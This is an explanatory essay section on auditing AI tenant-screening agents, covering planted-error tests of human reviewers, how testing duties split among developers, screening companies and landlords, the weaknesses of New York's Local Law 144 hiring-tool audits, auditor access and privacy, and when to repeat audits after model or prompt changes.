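The rate at which reviewers follow wrong recommendations should be a share of the wrong recommendations, not of everything reviewed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. Because the AI's advice was right in some of the 560, the pathologists must have followed a larger share of the wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors worse.

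The test should use invented applicants, so that nobody loses an apartment because of it. Reviewers can know that tests happen, but not which files are tests. They should work at their normal pace and on their usual screen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. So if reviewers can accept the AI's recommendation with one click but have to write a memo to a regional manager to override it, the test must require the same memo.

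It also helps to have reviewers judge some files without seeing any recommendation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that recommendations can change how much evidence people require before they decide, even when their overall accuracy looks the same, and that experts were as susceptible as novices.

Finally, the auditor should compare overrides by race. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which Kentucky judges overrode recommended bail terms to impose harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A landlord's reviewers could likewise overturn denials more often for white applicants.

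The same test could be used in enforcement. Two property managers in Colorado have agreed to review their screening service's recommendations, and planted errors would show whether their reviews catch mistakes.

### Who can see, change and test each part

No single company controls the whole system. The table shows one way to divide the work in a typical arrangement, where a screening company builds an agent on another developer's model and sells it to landlords.

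| Part | Who can see it | Who can change it | Who should test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Developer, though the screening company can switch models | Developer for general bias, screening company on rental files |
| Screening company's instructions | Screening company | Screening company | Screening company |
| Landlord's criteria and prompt | Landlord and screening company | Landlord | Landlord, with test files from the screening company |
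| Records and matching rules | Screening company, and its data suppliers in part | Screening company | Screening company, by planting records |
| Cutoffs and default settings | Landlord and screening company | Landlord, within the options on offer | Both, by comparing approval rates |
| Human review | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord, by planting wrong recommendations |

The developer's main additional duty is to announce changes and keep the old version available long enough for others to compare it with the new one. Contracts can require this. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers to demand audit support and notice of changes from their vendors, and landlords could do the same.

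The table describes practical control, which differs from legal liability. The landlord's control decided the CoreLogic case, but a court could also hold landlords liable for using a score whose formula they can't see. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes mapping the links between companies and an AI system and weighting each link by the evidence of fault. In the SafeRent case, one link would run from SafeRent to the scoring model it designed. The map could help a court organize the evidence, but judges would still have to decide how much weight to give each link.

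### What happened in New York City

New York City has required audits of similar software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The summary must give selection or scoring rates by race and sex and the ratios between those rates, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

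For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough, and employers judge that for themselves. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. A similar law for tenant screening should cover any score or recommendation that a landlord receives, whatever the landlord claims to do with it.

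The published audits were often poor. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analyzed all 116 they could find. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit containing few or none of its own decisions. About 16 percent of the audits used test data instead of real applicants, and in some of these the auditor generated the scores at random. Many audits also omitted the tool's version number, which made it hard to tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants.

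The most common problem, found in 83 percent of the audits, was that some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 70 percent of white applicants, so the ratio of the two rates is 0.86. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants would be between 60/150 = 40 percent and 110/150 = 73 percent, depending on how many of the 50 were selected, and the ratio could be from 0.57 to 1.05.

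Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios would have been below 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in employment cases. If the missing applicants had the same racial and sex makeup as the others, 28 percent would have been below 0.8.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, which misrouted 75 percent of them, so they never reached the agency. The agency agreed to adopt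 most of the comptroller's recommendations.

### Who should audit, and with what access

In New York the employer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, but they found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. SafeRent's settlement has a better arrangement because it names a civil rights group as the validator unless both sides agree on another organization. For routine audits, a regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and bill the screening company.

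An auditor's independence is of little use without access to the system being audited. *Null Compliance* points out that employers and their auditors usually can't examine the vendor's software or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect.

For tenant screening, an auditor should at least be able to run test files through the landlord's actual setup, change the inputs and read the logs. The planted-record, reason and reviewer tests need only this access. Access to the model's internal numbers would allow experiments like editing out the direction that represents race, but most audits don't need it.

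This is also the best reply to companies that object on trade secret grounds. SafeRent's competitors would benefit from seeing its weights, but an auditor can test a score without seeing them. The objection still has some force, because someone who runs enough test files can work out much of the formula. A confidentiality agreement and a limit on the number of test files would reduce that risk.

Privacy is a more serious problem. A complete log contains pay stubs, debts and other people's court records, which would be very useful to a thief. The company can store Social Security numbers separately, restrict who may open a file, and delete the logs once the deadline for legal claims has passed. The planted-record and reviewer tests need only invented applicants, but comparing approval rates requires real applicants' files and some information about their race, which only the auditor needs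 to see.

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of 200 test files, the reviewer test takes about 17 hours, which is reasonable for a company with thousands of apartments but far too long for a landlord with six. The screening company should therefore test the common configurations once for all its small customers. Landlords might also give up the software and go back to a plain credit score cutoff, which could be less fair and would escape the audit. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some New York employers avoided hiring tools because of the city's law.

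Companies also fear that an audit will give plaintiffs evidence against them. *Null Compliance* calculates that ignoring the New York law costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer may prefer not to know whether its tool discriminates. Laws could ease this fear by giving companies some credit for testing. A Connecticut employment law that takes effect in October 2027 will let courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, according to Washington Legal Foundation. Partial credit seems better than complete immunity, which would reward audits that use random scores.

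### When to audit again

An annual audit is too infrequent for software that can change overnight. Lee and colleagues compared two admissions models that differed only in that one was trained on an additional year of data, and the models gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* shows that racial bias can reverse direction between generations of language models, so last year's audit may even be wrong about which group the model favors.

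Editing a prompt can have similar effects. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested prompts meant to stop models from favoring job candidates who expressed trust in AI, and also counted a reversed preference as a failure. A landlord who adds a fairness instruction should check whether it creates new gaps in either direction.

Not every change requires a full audit.

| Change | What to repeat |
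|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything |
| Edited prompt, instructions or criteria | Approval rates and the reason test |
| New data supplier, search tool or matching rule | Approval rates and the planted-record test |
| New cutoff or default setting | Approval rates |
| New reviewers, heavier workload or redesigned screen | The reviewer test |

Developers may also change a model without telling anyone. To catch this, the screening company can run the same 200 test files every week. If 4 percent of decisions normally change between runs, about eight decisions will differ from one week to the next. If 25 differ, something has probably changed, and the company should find out what before the agent screens more applicants.
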